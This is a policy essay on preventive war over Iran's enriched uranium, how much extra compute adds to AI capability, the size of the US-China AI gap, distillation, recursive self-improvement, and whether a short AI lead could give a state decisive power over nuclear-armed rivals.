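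Bombing a centrifuge hall doesn't undo the enrichment already done. Suppose Iran still had its 60 percent enriched uranium and could run 170 advanced centrifuges in a hidden hall, each doing 5 SWU a year. The centrifuges would need more than six years to produce enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, but less than two months from the 60 percent uranium, or about four weeks if Iran were willing to waste some of it. A hall of that size would have made little difference in 2015 but could be decisive now.

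### Why a state might attack before its rival grows stronger

Fearon explained in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why a state may fight now even though both sides would prefer a bargain. Robert Powell generalized the argument in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). The danger of war comes from a large, rapid shift in power, because the rising state can't credibly promise not to use its new strength later.

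Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 each year, and both value each year's benefits a tenth less than the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The declining state would have a half chance of winning a war today, and fighting would reduce its benefits by 1. War is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4 to it. If it waits, its chance of winning will fall by Δ next year and stay there. Its rival will then offer only what the weakened state could get by fighting, which is 4 − 10Δ.

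The most the rival can offer in the meantime is all of this year's benefits. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9(4 − 10Δ) = 4.6 − 9Δ,

and the declining state prefers it as long as Δ is below about 0.067. A loss of five percentage points in a year leaves room for a bargain, while a loss of ten does not. But if the same ten points are spread over two years, five at a time, peace is possible again in both years. Neither state has to be irrational or misinformed for the faster shift to cause a war.

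How large a shift a state will tolerate also depends on its current chance of winning and the cost of war. A state with a 90 percent chance of winning today would attack to prevent a yearly loss of slightly more than two percentage points, because it already expects to win nearly everything and its rival has little more to offer. But if war would cost a state more than it could hope to win, no shift makes attacking worthwhile.

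That last condition fits the Soviet-American case. Some American officials argued for preventive war in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when the United States was far ahead and the Soviet Union was building its first bombs. Their superiors rejected the idea, partly because a war would have been terrible for Europe even then. Once Soviet forces could survive an attack and retaliate, the damage to the United States would have been unacceptable. The later Soviet build-up was large, but it took years, and no single year's additions gave either side the ability to disarm the other in a first strike. A sudden nationwide missile defence might have been more dangerous, because it could have reduced the damage an attacker would suffer in retaliation as well as changing the odds of winning.

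Iran fits the theory less well. A first bomb would be the kind of shift the theory describes, and Iran had no easy way to renounce it while it kept a large stock and restricted inspections. But Iran had enough 60 percent uranium for a bomb by about the end of 2022, and nobody launched a major attack on its plants for more than two years. In that time Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's own air defences, which made attacking less dangerous. That probably influenced the timing of the June 2025 attack at least as much as the last hundred kilograms of uranium did.

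The 2026 war is even harder to explain as a response to rising capacity, because Iran's known enrichment plants had been out of action for months. Fear of the missing stock could partly explain it. But the first strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which suggests the attackers had wider aims than delaying a bomb.

A threshold that governments believe in can restrain a state or expose it to attack. At the United Nations in 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line on a picture of a bomb to mark the point where Iran would have enough 20 percent enriched uranium for one weapon. Iran then converted part of that stock into a form less convenient for further enrichment and stayed below the line. By 2025 it was well past that point and still had no bomb. A state in this position alarms its enemies but cannot deter them. The period just before it gets a bomb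 is the most dangerous if its enemies believe they will soon lose their chance to attack.

Published estimates can strengthen that belief. A government told "two weeks" may treat it as a deadline, although the figure covers only the time needed to enrich the uranium and relies on a conventional assumption about how much a bomb requires. The remedy is to set the limit far enough below the point where a first strike or a bomb becomes possible that no government has to decide within days how to respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to do this by keeping Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

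Since the attacks, both sides have had a commitment problem. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to readmit inspectors without further delay, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). A day earlier, Iran, Russia and China had said that full inspections require an end to threats and "credible assurances" that the attacks won't recur. Hezbollah's television channel, Al-Manar, carried their statement in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026). Fighting was continuing that week, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), so such assurances would have been hard to believe.

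Inspection adds to the difficulty because, as Schelling warned in 1960, authentic information about a rival's forces may reveal more than the rival can tolerate, including targets. If Iran shows inspectors where its uranium is, it may reassure governments that fear a hidden bomb, but it also risks telling the United States and Israel where to strike. Grossi has promised to protect confidential information and proposed that inspectors return gradually. This would limit what Iran risks at each stage, but Iran would eventually have to show inspectors the 440.9 kilograms of uranium.

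## What an extra unit of computing power adds to AI capability

Each equal step in AI ability has tended to take several times as much training compute as the step before, so a developer that adds 10 percent to its compute gains very little. Enriching uranium, by contrast, gets easier as it goes on, because nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade is done once the material is enriched to 20 percent.

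Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next word in a text. When they balanced model size and training time well, the loss L fell with training compute C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a fall of 3.4 percent. A tenfold increase cuts it by 11 percent, and a 10 percent increase cuts it by about 0.5 percent. The proportional cut depends only on the ratio of new compute to old, so going from 10^26 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^26 cuts the loss by the same proportion as going from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25, although it takes ten times as much extra computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too big for the amount of text they trained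 them on. Their formula also includes a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute a developer uses.

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not the loss at which the model can plan a delivery route or break into a power company's network. The formulas of 2020 and 2022 also cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing for such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, credits reinforcement learning with the real leaps in capability. The old formulas are still good evidence about imitation, but they therefore describe a shrinking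 part of what developers do.

Comparisons of finished models are messier. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists it alongside estimates of training compute. These examples run to late 2025, and Epoch labels the compute figures for Qwen3-Max, Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
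|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 2.4 points higher, with overlapping margins of error. Kimi K2 Thinking used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 19 points higher than GPT-4. These comparisons don't refute the scaling laws, which compare models that differ only in scale. Much else changed between 2023 and 2025, including algorithmic efficiency, training data and the chance to learn from other companies' models.

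### Turning a compute ratio into months

Analysts often express a compute advantage as time. Suppose that effective compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, grows by a factor G each year for every developer. A developer with 1/R of the leader's compute then reaches the leader's present level after

T = log R / log G years.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The estimate was reported by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics.

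A sixteenfold increase in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and G, the yearly growth factor, is about 13. That rate would result if raw compute grew a little over fourfold a year and efficiency tripled. Ten percent more compute is log₂(1.1), or 0.14, of a doubling, so it is worth 0.45 of a month, or about two weeks.

Epoch's index couldn't detect a difference as small as two weeks of progress. Its highest score rose by 28 points between March 2023 and November 2025, a little under a point a month, so two weeks would add less than half a point. The margin of error on the top model's score was about eight points wide.

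MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch's compute estimates with a different set of test scores. It calculates that the compute needed to reach a given score halves every 2 months on a weighted average, or every 2.9 months at the median. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the writer Scott Alexander treats a tenfold compute advantage as worth a lead of one to two years.

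| Basis | Months per doubling | Lead from 16 times the compute | Value of 10 percent more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, weighted average | 2.0 | 8 months | 8 days |
| MIRI, median | 2.9 | 12 months | 12 days |
| IFP, as ChinaTalk reports it | 3.25 | 13 months | 14 days |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 to 7.2 | 14 to 29 months | 15 to 30 days |

The MIRI rates measure something slightly different, because they include whatever followers gain by copying and exclude any growth in followers' own chips. A reader who replied to the forum version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, thought the estimate was too high, but also thought that a threefold yearly gain was too low. At threefold a year, 10 percent more compute would be worth about a month. The time a large lead is worth therefore varies by a factor of nearly four depending on the rate used, but a 10 percent addition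 is worth somewhere between a week and a month at all of them.

A lead measured in months also depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If it grew only fourfold a year, a doubling would take six months and the same 16-fold advantage would equal a two-year lead, although the difference between the two sides' models would be no larger. If AI systems sped up AI research, effective compute would grow faster and the same advantage would equal fewer months.

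### Whose compute counts

Other estimates of the ratio are lower than 16. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent, a ratio of 5. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put it at roughly 10. At 3.25 months per doubling, those ratios give leads of 7.5 and 11 months.

National totals of computing power can mislead, because a company trains a model with its own chips and not its country's. AI Futures Project thought that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In its scenario, the Chinese government gathers 10 percent of world compute into one project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. The American project therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much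 compute, which is a lead of two or three months at IFP's rate. AI Futures Project itself forecast that China would lag by three to six months.

In theory, a Chinese lab that went from 1 percent of world compute to 10 percent would gain almost 11 months, even if China acquired no new chips. That is far more than a 10 percent change in imports could plausibly bring. But concentrating compute in one lab would take chips away from other Chinese companies, and merging rival labs might waste a lot of time.

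Chips also differ in how well they work together. Training a large model uses thousands of chips at once, and they lose time whenever they wait for data from one another. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Nvidia's NVLink connection is over ten times faster than the standard one on Huawei's Ascend 910C chip. Huawei's newer network still has less than half of NVLink's bandwidth. Two clusters with the same total FLOP/s can therefore take quite different times to train the same model.

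The effect of "10 percent more compute" also depends on where the compute goes. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. If OpenAI had put an extra 10 percent entirely into those final runs, it would have doubled the spending on them. The two-week figure assumes that a developer increases all uses of compute in proportion. Doubling the final run alone might gain more than two weeks, but probably not the full 3.25 months, because the developer would have done no extra experiments to learn how to use the larger run.

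### What safety rules would cost

Alexander used the ratio to argue that AI safety laws would hardly affect the race with China. He assumed that a company might spend $25 million testing a model that cost $25 billion or more to train. People at AI companies told him to allow ten times as much, or about 1 percent of training costs, mainly to cover complexity, staff and delay. He added another 1 percent to allow for stricter rules later. A tenfold American advantage would then fall to about 9.8 times, which would set the United States back three days at IFP's rate and at most a week at his own.

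He then considered what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. Each would raise costs by 10 percent, equivalent to losing two weeks. Together they would multiply costs by 2.6 and reduce a tenfold advantage to 3.9-fold, a loss of four and a half months. Alexander accepted that a loss this large might decide a close race. Nobody would oppose any one of these rules on competitive grounds, so this is again the problem of gradual steps. For comparison, he cited an IFP projection that large sales of advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage to about twofold. A drop from tenfold to twofold would mean losing about seven and a half months.

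Alexander converts every regulatory burden into compute, which weakens his estimate because a rule can hold up a training run for a month even if the paperwork costs almost nothing. His estimate is persuasive for disclosure and testing done alongside development, but much less so for a licence that a company has to wait for.

### What distillation recovers

In distillation, a developer prompts one model and uses its answers to train another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. Companies openly distill their own models, but American companies object when rivals do it to their models at scale and without permission. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months (Hindustan Times).

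IFP estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which fits the rate above, since four times is two doublings. The remaining gap of 6.5 months is close to the seven that Epoch measures.

The agreement is weaker support than it looks. If IFP had overestimated both the value of American chips and the value of distillation, the errors would cancel and the answer would still look right. A fivefold advantage with no distillation would produce a gap of 7.5 months. IFP also used separate evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments, in which 800,000 examples from its strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. But the small model was learning from a much better one made by the same company, so the result can't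 show how much a leading lab gains from a rival that is slightly ahead.

Some people who follow Chinese models closely are doubtful. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described very mixed, and says outsiders can't easily know how much else the labs collected. Beren thinks distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which needs its own compute. By contrast, ChinaTalk suspects 6.5 months is too low, because followers also benefit from leaked techniques and from training data that gets cheaper after a few months.

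American companies are now trying to stop it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data taken by 90 to 99 percent. But even a 99 percent cut to 180 million messages would still leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but they still have to show customers the software it writes for them.

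Anthropic has claimed that closing the loopholes in chip controls and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese labs. It competes with those labs and would gain from such rules. At IFP's rate, a 12-month lead would take about 13 times China's compute, which is roughly what the top American labs already have, and a 24-month lead would take about 170 times China's compute.

The comparison of distillation to "four times as many chips" leaves out that a lab with the extra chips could in principle overtake the leader, while a lab that copies runs out of material as it catches up. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought the method could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Distillation also depends on access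 to the leader's models, so if American labs held back each new model for six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, as ChinaTalk points out.

### How large the gap is

Epoch's figure of seven months is an average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Much of the spread comes from release dates. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model, released in July 2025, scored slightly lower than o3 on Epoch's index, so it was seven months behind o3's announcement but three months behind its release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's average because American companies often use their best models internally before selling them.

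Rankings change for the same reason. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and fell to ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The model had not changed, but American companies had released new ones.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance (Hindustan Times, *China is having another AI moment*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a U.S. government body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Mozilla estimated a much smaller gap of 4.4 months for open models generally, based on the length of task that a model can complete (Tom's Hardware,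 *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

By late November 2026, the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the tighter rules and the crackdown on distillation might widen the gap between American and Chinese AI to nine months. A change of two or three months would equal roughly a doubling of compute, but credible tests differ by more than that in their estimates of the gap.

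### More copies and more experiments

By contrast, 10 percent more compute for running models can run about 10 percent more copies of the same model for the same hours. RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees, and a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many. Whether the extra copies add 10 percent more value depends on the job. A company answering customers' questions may already have enough copies, while an intelligence agency reading intercepted messages may keep benefiting from more.

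Running even one copy of a model takes a minimum amount of hardware. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and vLLM, a program for running models, requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors. An owner with four can't fit the model into the processors' own memory. Beyond the minimum, more hardware allows more copies or faster answers. According to Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scores about 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below. A tenfold increase in hardware could therefore help one owner a great deal and another not at all, depending on whether it takes them past a minimum.

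Running more copies of a model can partly make up for its weakness. If a model succeeds at a task 4 percent of the time, 50 independent attempts have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one success. Repeated attempts work well for mathematical proofs and for finding software flaws on one's own machine, where a failed attempt uses only computing time. They work badly against a guarded network, because its owners may notice as early as the second attempt.

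Researchers use compute to run experiments, and their progress may be limited by people or by chips. AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AI systems multiplied research talent a thousandfold while compute stayed the same, and found that progress would be only 25 times faster. It concluded that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make little difference. That seems too strong, because if each doubling of talent sped up research by the same factor, twice the talent would make research about 1.4 times as fast and four times the talent about 1.9 times as fast.

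The group's better argument is that research findings leak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A rival can learn from someone else's experiments, but it gets no work from model copies running in someone else's data centre. A country that wants an advantage it can keep to itself might therefore do better to use extra chips to run models rather than experiments.

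Scarce computing power may also make researchers more inventive. In written testimony to a House committee, the China analyst Kyle Chan wrote that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese labs, largely out of necessity. ChinaTalk, following Epoch's Anson Ho, sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to find improvements faster, since labs with more can try more ideas. Both can be right, but an efficiency trick narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than its rival, which can usually copy it.

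### When a smooth score hides a step

Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes 4 percent of attacks. At 95 percent it completes 21 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 74 percent. A test of single steps would show modest, steady improvement even as successful attacks went from rare to common.

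In 2026, AI may have improved sharply in one area without a visible speed-up overall. According to an IFP report on automating AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos marked a significant jump in the cyber capabilities of leading models, but as of August 2026, Epoch's independent testing showed no recent speed-up in AI capability as a whole. Both findings can be true because an average dilutes a change in one area. If cyber tests made up a twentieth of an index and scores on them rose by 20 points, the index would rise by one point.

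Evidence for a step in capability is still limited. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models began a faster trend in overall capability, which would make the cyber gains part of a wider improvement rather than a separate jump. A new model can also look like a jump because months have passed since the last one. To tell whether there was a step, evaluators would need results from many versions of a model trained with gradually increasing compute, and companies rarely release those.

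A single figure for the gap between American and Chinese models can hide the same unevenness. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was much weaker in cybersecurity, software development and abstract reasoning. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a smaller one, finding that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The two estimates could easily differ because the institutes tested different tasks, though The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda.

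80,000 Hours expects China to be only months behind the United States in having a model as good as Mythos. Until then, American companies and agencies can use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems before a rival finds them. Ten percent more compute might lengthen that period by two weeks. That could matter a good deal to a hospital halfway through replacing its software, but very little if the hospital hasn't started.

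## Whether a small lead in AI can become permanent

If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, the developer with the best system would also have the best researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this might give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate all rivals. That would depend largely on how long the improvement took compared with the leader's head start. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it in a few days, a project three months behind could not catch up in time. If the change took twenty years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

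To become permanent, a short lead would have to grow, and the leader would then have to be able to use it against someone. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

### Two rivals in a simple model

Let x be a developer's AI capability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dx/dt = x^k.

The exponent k measures the strength of the feedback. When capability rises by 1 percent, the speed of improvement rises by k percent. If k is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them, and percentage growth slows down. If k is 1, growth is exponential. If k is above 1, percentage growth speeds up.

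In this example, the leader starts with a capability of 1.1, its rival starts with 1.0, and neither affects the other. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the rival's.

| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.10 | no finite value |

With k = 2, the leader is at 110 and the rival at 10 when t = 0.9, a ratio of 11. The leader's capability becomes infinite at t = 0.91 and the rival's at t = 1. No real capability can become infinite, so the formula must stop applying at some earlier point. The ratio of 11 depends on the formula still applying at t = 0.9.

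There would also be little warning. With k = 2, the ratio reaches 2 at t = 0.82 and 11 only 0.08 later. Someone measuring the two developers at t = 0.5 would have to distinguish a ratio of 1.22 from one of 1.10. That is hard to do when credible tests already disagree by months about the gap between American and Chinese models.

The lead grows much less if k is only slightly above 1. By the time the rival has grown a hundredfold, the ratio of leader to rival has risen from 1.1 to 1.16 if k = 1.1, and to 3.5 if k = 1.5. A small lead becomes large only if k is well above 1 or growth continues through a great many doublings before reaching a limit.

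Measured in time, the lead never changes. At every k, the rival needs between 0.09 and 0.10 units of time to get from 1.0 to 1.1, and it stays that far behind. If it is seven months behind today, it will still be seven months behind when the leader's AI is eleven times as capable as its own, and it will match that AI seven months later. A high k only increases what the leader can do in those seven months. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use that time to stop the rival.

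When k = 0.5, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls to 1.02 by t = 10, but the difference between them grows from 0.1 to 0.59. The leader's odds in a contest therefore worsen if they depend on the ratio, but improve if they depend on the difference.

### Copying, limits and theft

The model leaves out any interaction between the leader and the rival. Suppose the rival also learns from the leader, which adds s(x₁ − x₂) to its rate of improvement, where x₁ is the leader's capability and x₂ the rival's. With k = 2, the ratio x₁/x₂ then shrinks as long as s is larger than x₂. If s is 3, the rival gains ground until it has tripled its capability and loses ground after that. Copying at a constant speed can delay the point at which the leader pulls away, but it can't keep up with accelerating research.

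A shared limit would close the gap. If shortages of chips or electricity kept anyone from going above 100, the leader would reach that level at t = 0.90 and the rival at t = 0.99, and they would be equal from then on. Theft could close the gap sooner. A rival that stole the leader's model at t = 0.9 would immediately multiply its capability by eleven, so the incentive to steal grows with the lead. The mathematical model also assumes that the rival won't retaliate, however badly it is losing.

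### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that machines might do all the research and still make slower and slower progress, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be one if a machine could design better machines.

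Their test is the same as the one in the model above. They ask whether a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency would speed up further improvement by more than 1 percent if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1. AI might differ because better algorithms produce better AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. For this loop to sustain an acceleration, the product of three numbers has to be greater than 1:

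- the return to research, meaning how fast efficiency grows compared with the effort that goes into it
- the extra research effort that a more capable AI provides
- the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Using Epoch AI's data, they put the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch's index. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore make AI research at least 15 percent (1/6.5) more productive. Their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is 9 percent, so the loop would have to be about 70 percent stronger. They think it has been strengthening and don't rule out that it will become self-sustaining soon.

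The conclusion is sensitive to numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. The paper lists one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. In the same formula, that estimate raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the requirement from 15 percent to about 7, which the estimated 9 percent would already exceed. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the requirement again. The finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess from poor data, and the paper itself calls the calculation "very rough".

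Most of the evidence that the loop is getting stronger comes from AI companies and people who work with AI. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do and employs Cunningham, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model gives a figure of about 4 times. The company says its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

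None of these figures measures the quantity in the formula. An engineer who writes eight times as much code may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. A share that grows a hundredfold can't have started above 1 percent, so OpenAI's figure may mostly reflect how little it used such models before. Still, the measures all point upward, and they come from different companies and surveys. A better test would randomly assign more capable AI to some research teams than to others and compare how much each team discovered.

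### Spurts that run out

Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, it may not stay that way. AI is already better at some parts of the work than at others. According to the company reports that Cunningham and colleagues review, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimization problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI helps improve only one. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would fall only by half. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other step.

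An AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. This would be a poor basis for dominating a rival, because the leader might have far better software for designing AI but only slightly better software for running a port or planning an air campaign.

In a slower loop, better models bring in revenue, which companies spend on more chips to build still better models. This loop gives the leader a limited advantage, because AI companies still pay for most of their expansion with outside investment. A follower with patient investors or government support can keep buying chips while it is behind.

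The follower may also be able to use the leader's models to speed up its own research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a compute advantage grows into an algorithmic advantage and then into a durable lead, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and its best models increasingly help to build their successors. But it also criticizes Chinese labs for using American models as research tools. A company that sells its best model to everyone speeds up its competitors' research as well as its own. To keep that benefit to itself, it would have to withhold the model and give up the revenue that pays for its chips.

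### How a lead might become power

Anthropic describes several ways in which a capable model could give its owner power over others. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American labs are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match a model they release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American agencies and companies use that time to repair their own software and weaken Chinese hacking. The lead also attracts allies and scientists and gives the United States more influence over China in negotiations.

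Software is the most convincing part of the case, because a government can use a new cyber capability almost at once. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic extends the argument to targeting and drone swarms, saying that a government could field new capabilities "in weeks, not years", but a government could field drone swarms that quickly only if it already had the drones.

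In Anthropic's other scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind, but China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces, and the balance of power shifts in its favour. This weakens the claim that the best model decides the outcome. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won. It argues that one side can hold a continuing advantage that it has to keep defending, which is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's.

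Science would be the most direct route to a decisive advantage. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on detecting submarines by a factor of ten. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Such a scientific lead could threaten the forces expected to survive a first strike, on which mutual deterrence depends.

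The factor of ten is an illustration. The paper acknowledges that there are very few measurements of how AI affects scientific progress and no sound way to extrapolate from them. Some of the researchers it cites think AI could even slow science by making wrong theories predict well enough that nobody replaces them.

Pruet and colleagues also describe how steady progress in planning could produce a sudden advantage. Suppose that a tempting move leads to disaster on the sixth step. A planner who can look five steps ahead will fall into the trap, but one who can look six ahead will avoid it, even though the extra step makes no difference to most moves. This certainly happens in chess, but it is less reliable in war, where neither side knows where all the forces are and a cautious commander can keep a reserve against surprises.

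### Surviving nuclear forces

James Fearon, whose model of gradual concessions appeared earlier, argues that a lead in AI will not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny fraction of its wealth and warheads. Even so, the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. If that much superiority doesn't bring control over North Korea, Fearon sees little reason to think better AI would bring control over China or the United States.

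The leader could escape this only with a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's weapons or with a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working correctly together in an operation nobody could rehearse. If an attack needed a thousand separate steps and each was 99.9 percent reliable, all of them would succeed only 37 percent of the time. AI could make each step more reliable, but without a real test the attacker would not know how reliable the whole operation was.

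The defender would respond too, and could build decoys, hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. This partly answers OpenAI's submarine example, but it would work only if the defender noticed the danger in time, and Fearon accepts that the race to restore secure forces could itself be dangerous.

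The timing problem affects both sides. A lead of seven months, or even two years, is shorter than the time it usually takes to design, build and install a new weapon system. An attacker that learned how to detect submarines would still have to install sensors across an ocean, probably while the defender was watching. A short lead is therefore most useful for attacks that need only software, but nuclear forces are among the hardest targets for such attacks because governments can isolate their control systems from outside networks.

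Fearon's argument is limited to invasion and coercion over vital interests, and it applies only to states with secure nuclear forces, which most countries don't have. He also allows that AI could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a while, if it could find every flaw in its own side's systems while disabling the enemy's communications. That might be enough to win a limited war over territory that neither side would risk a nuclear war for. He gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan that began by disabling American forces in the region. A state that lost such a war could also lose a great deal of influence, even if no state dominated all its rivals.

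### Slow armies and fast followers

Armed forces have to absorb a new technology before they can use it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a military that can't do this is like a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Fearon argues that an AI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but someone would still have to build the production lines, train the units and settle disputes between the departments involved. He thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which depends as much on politics and organisation as on the quality of its models.

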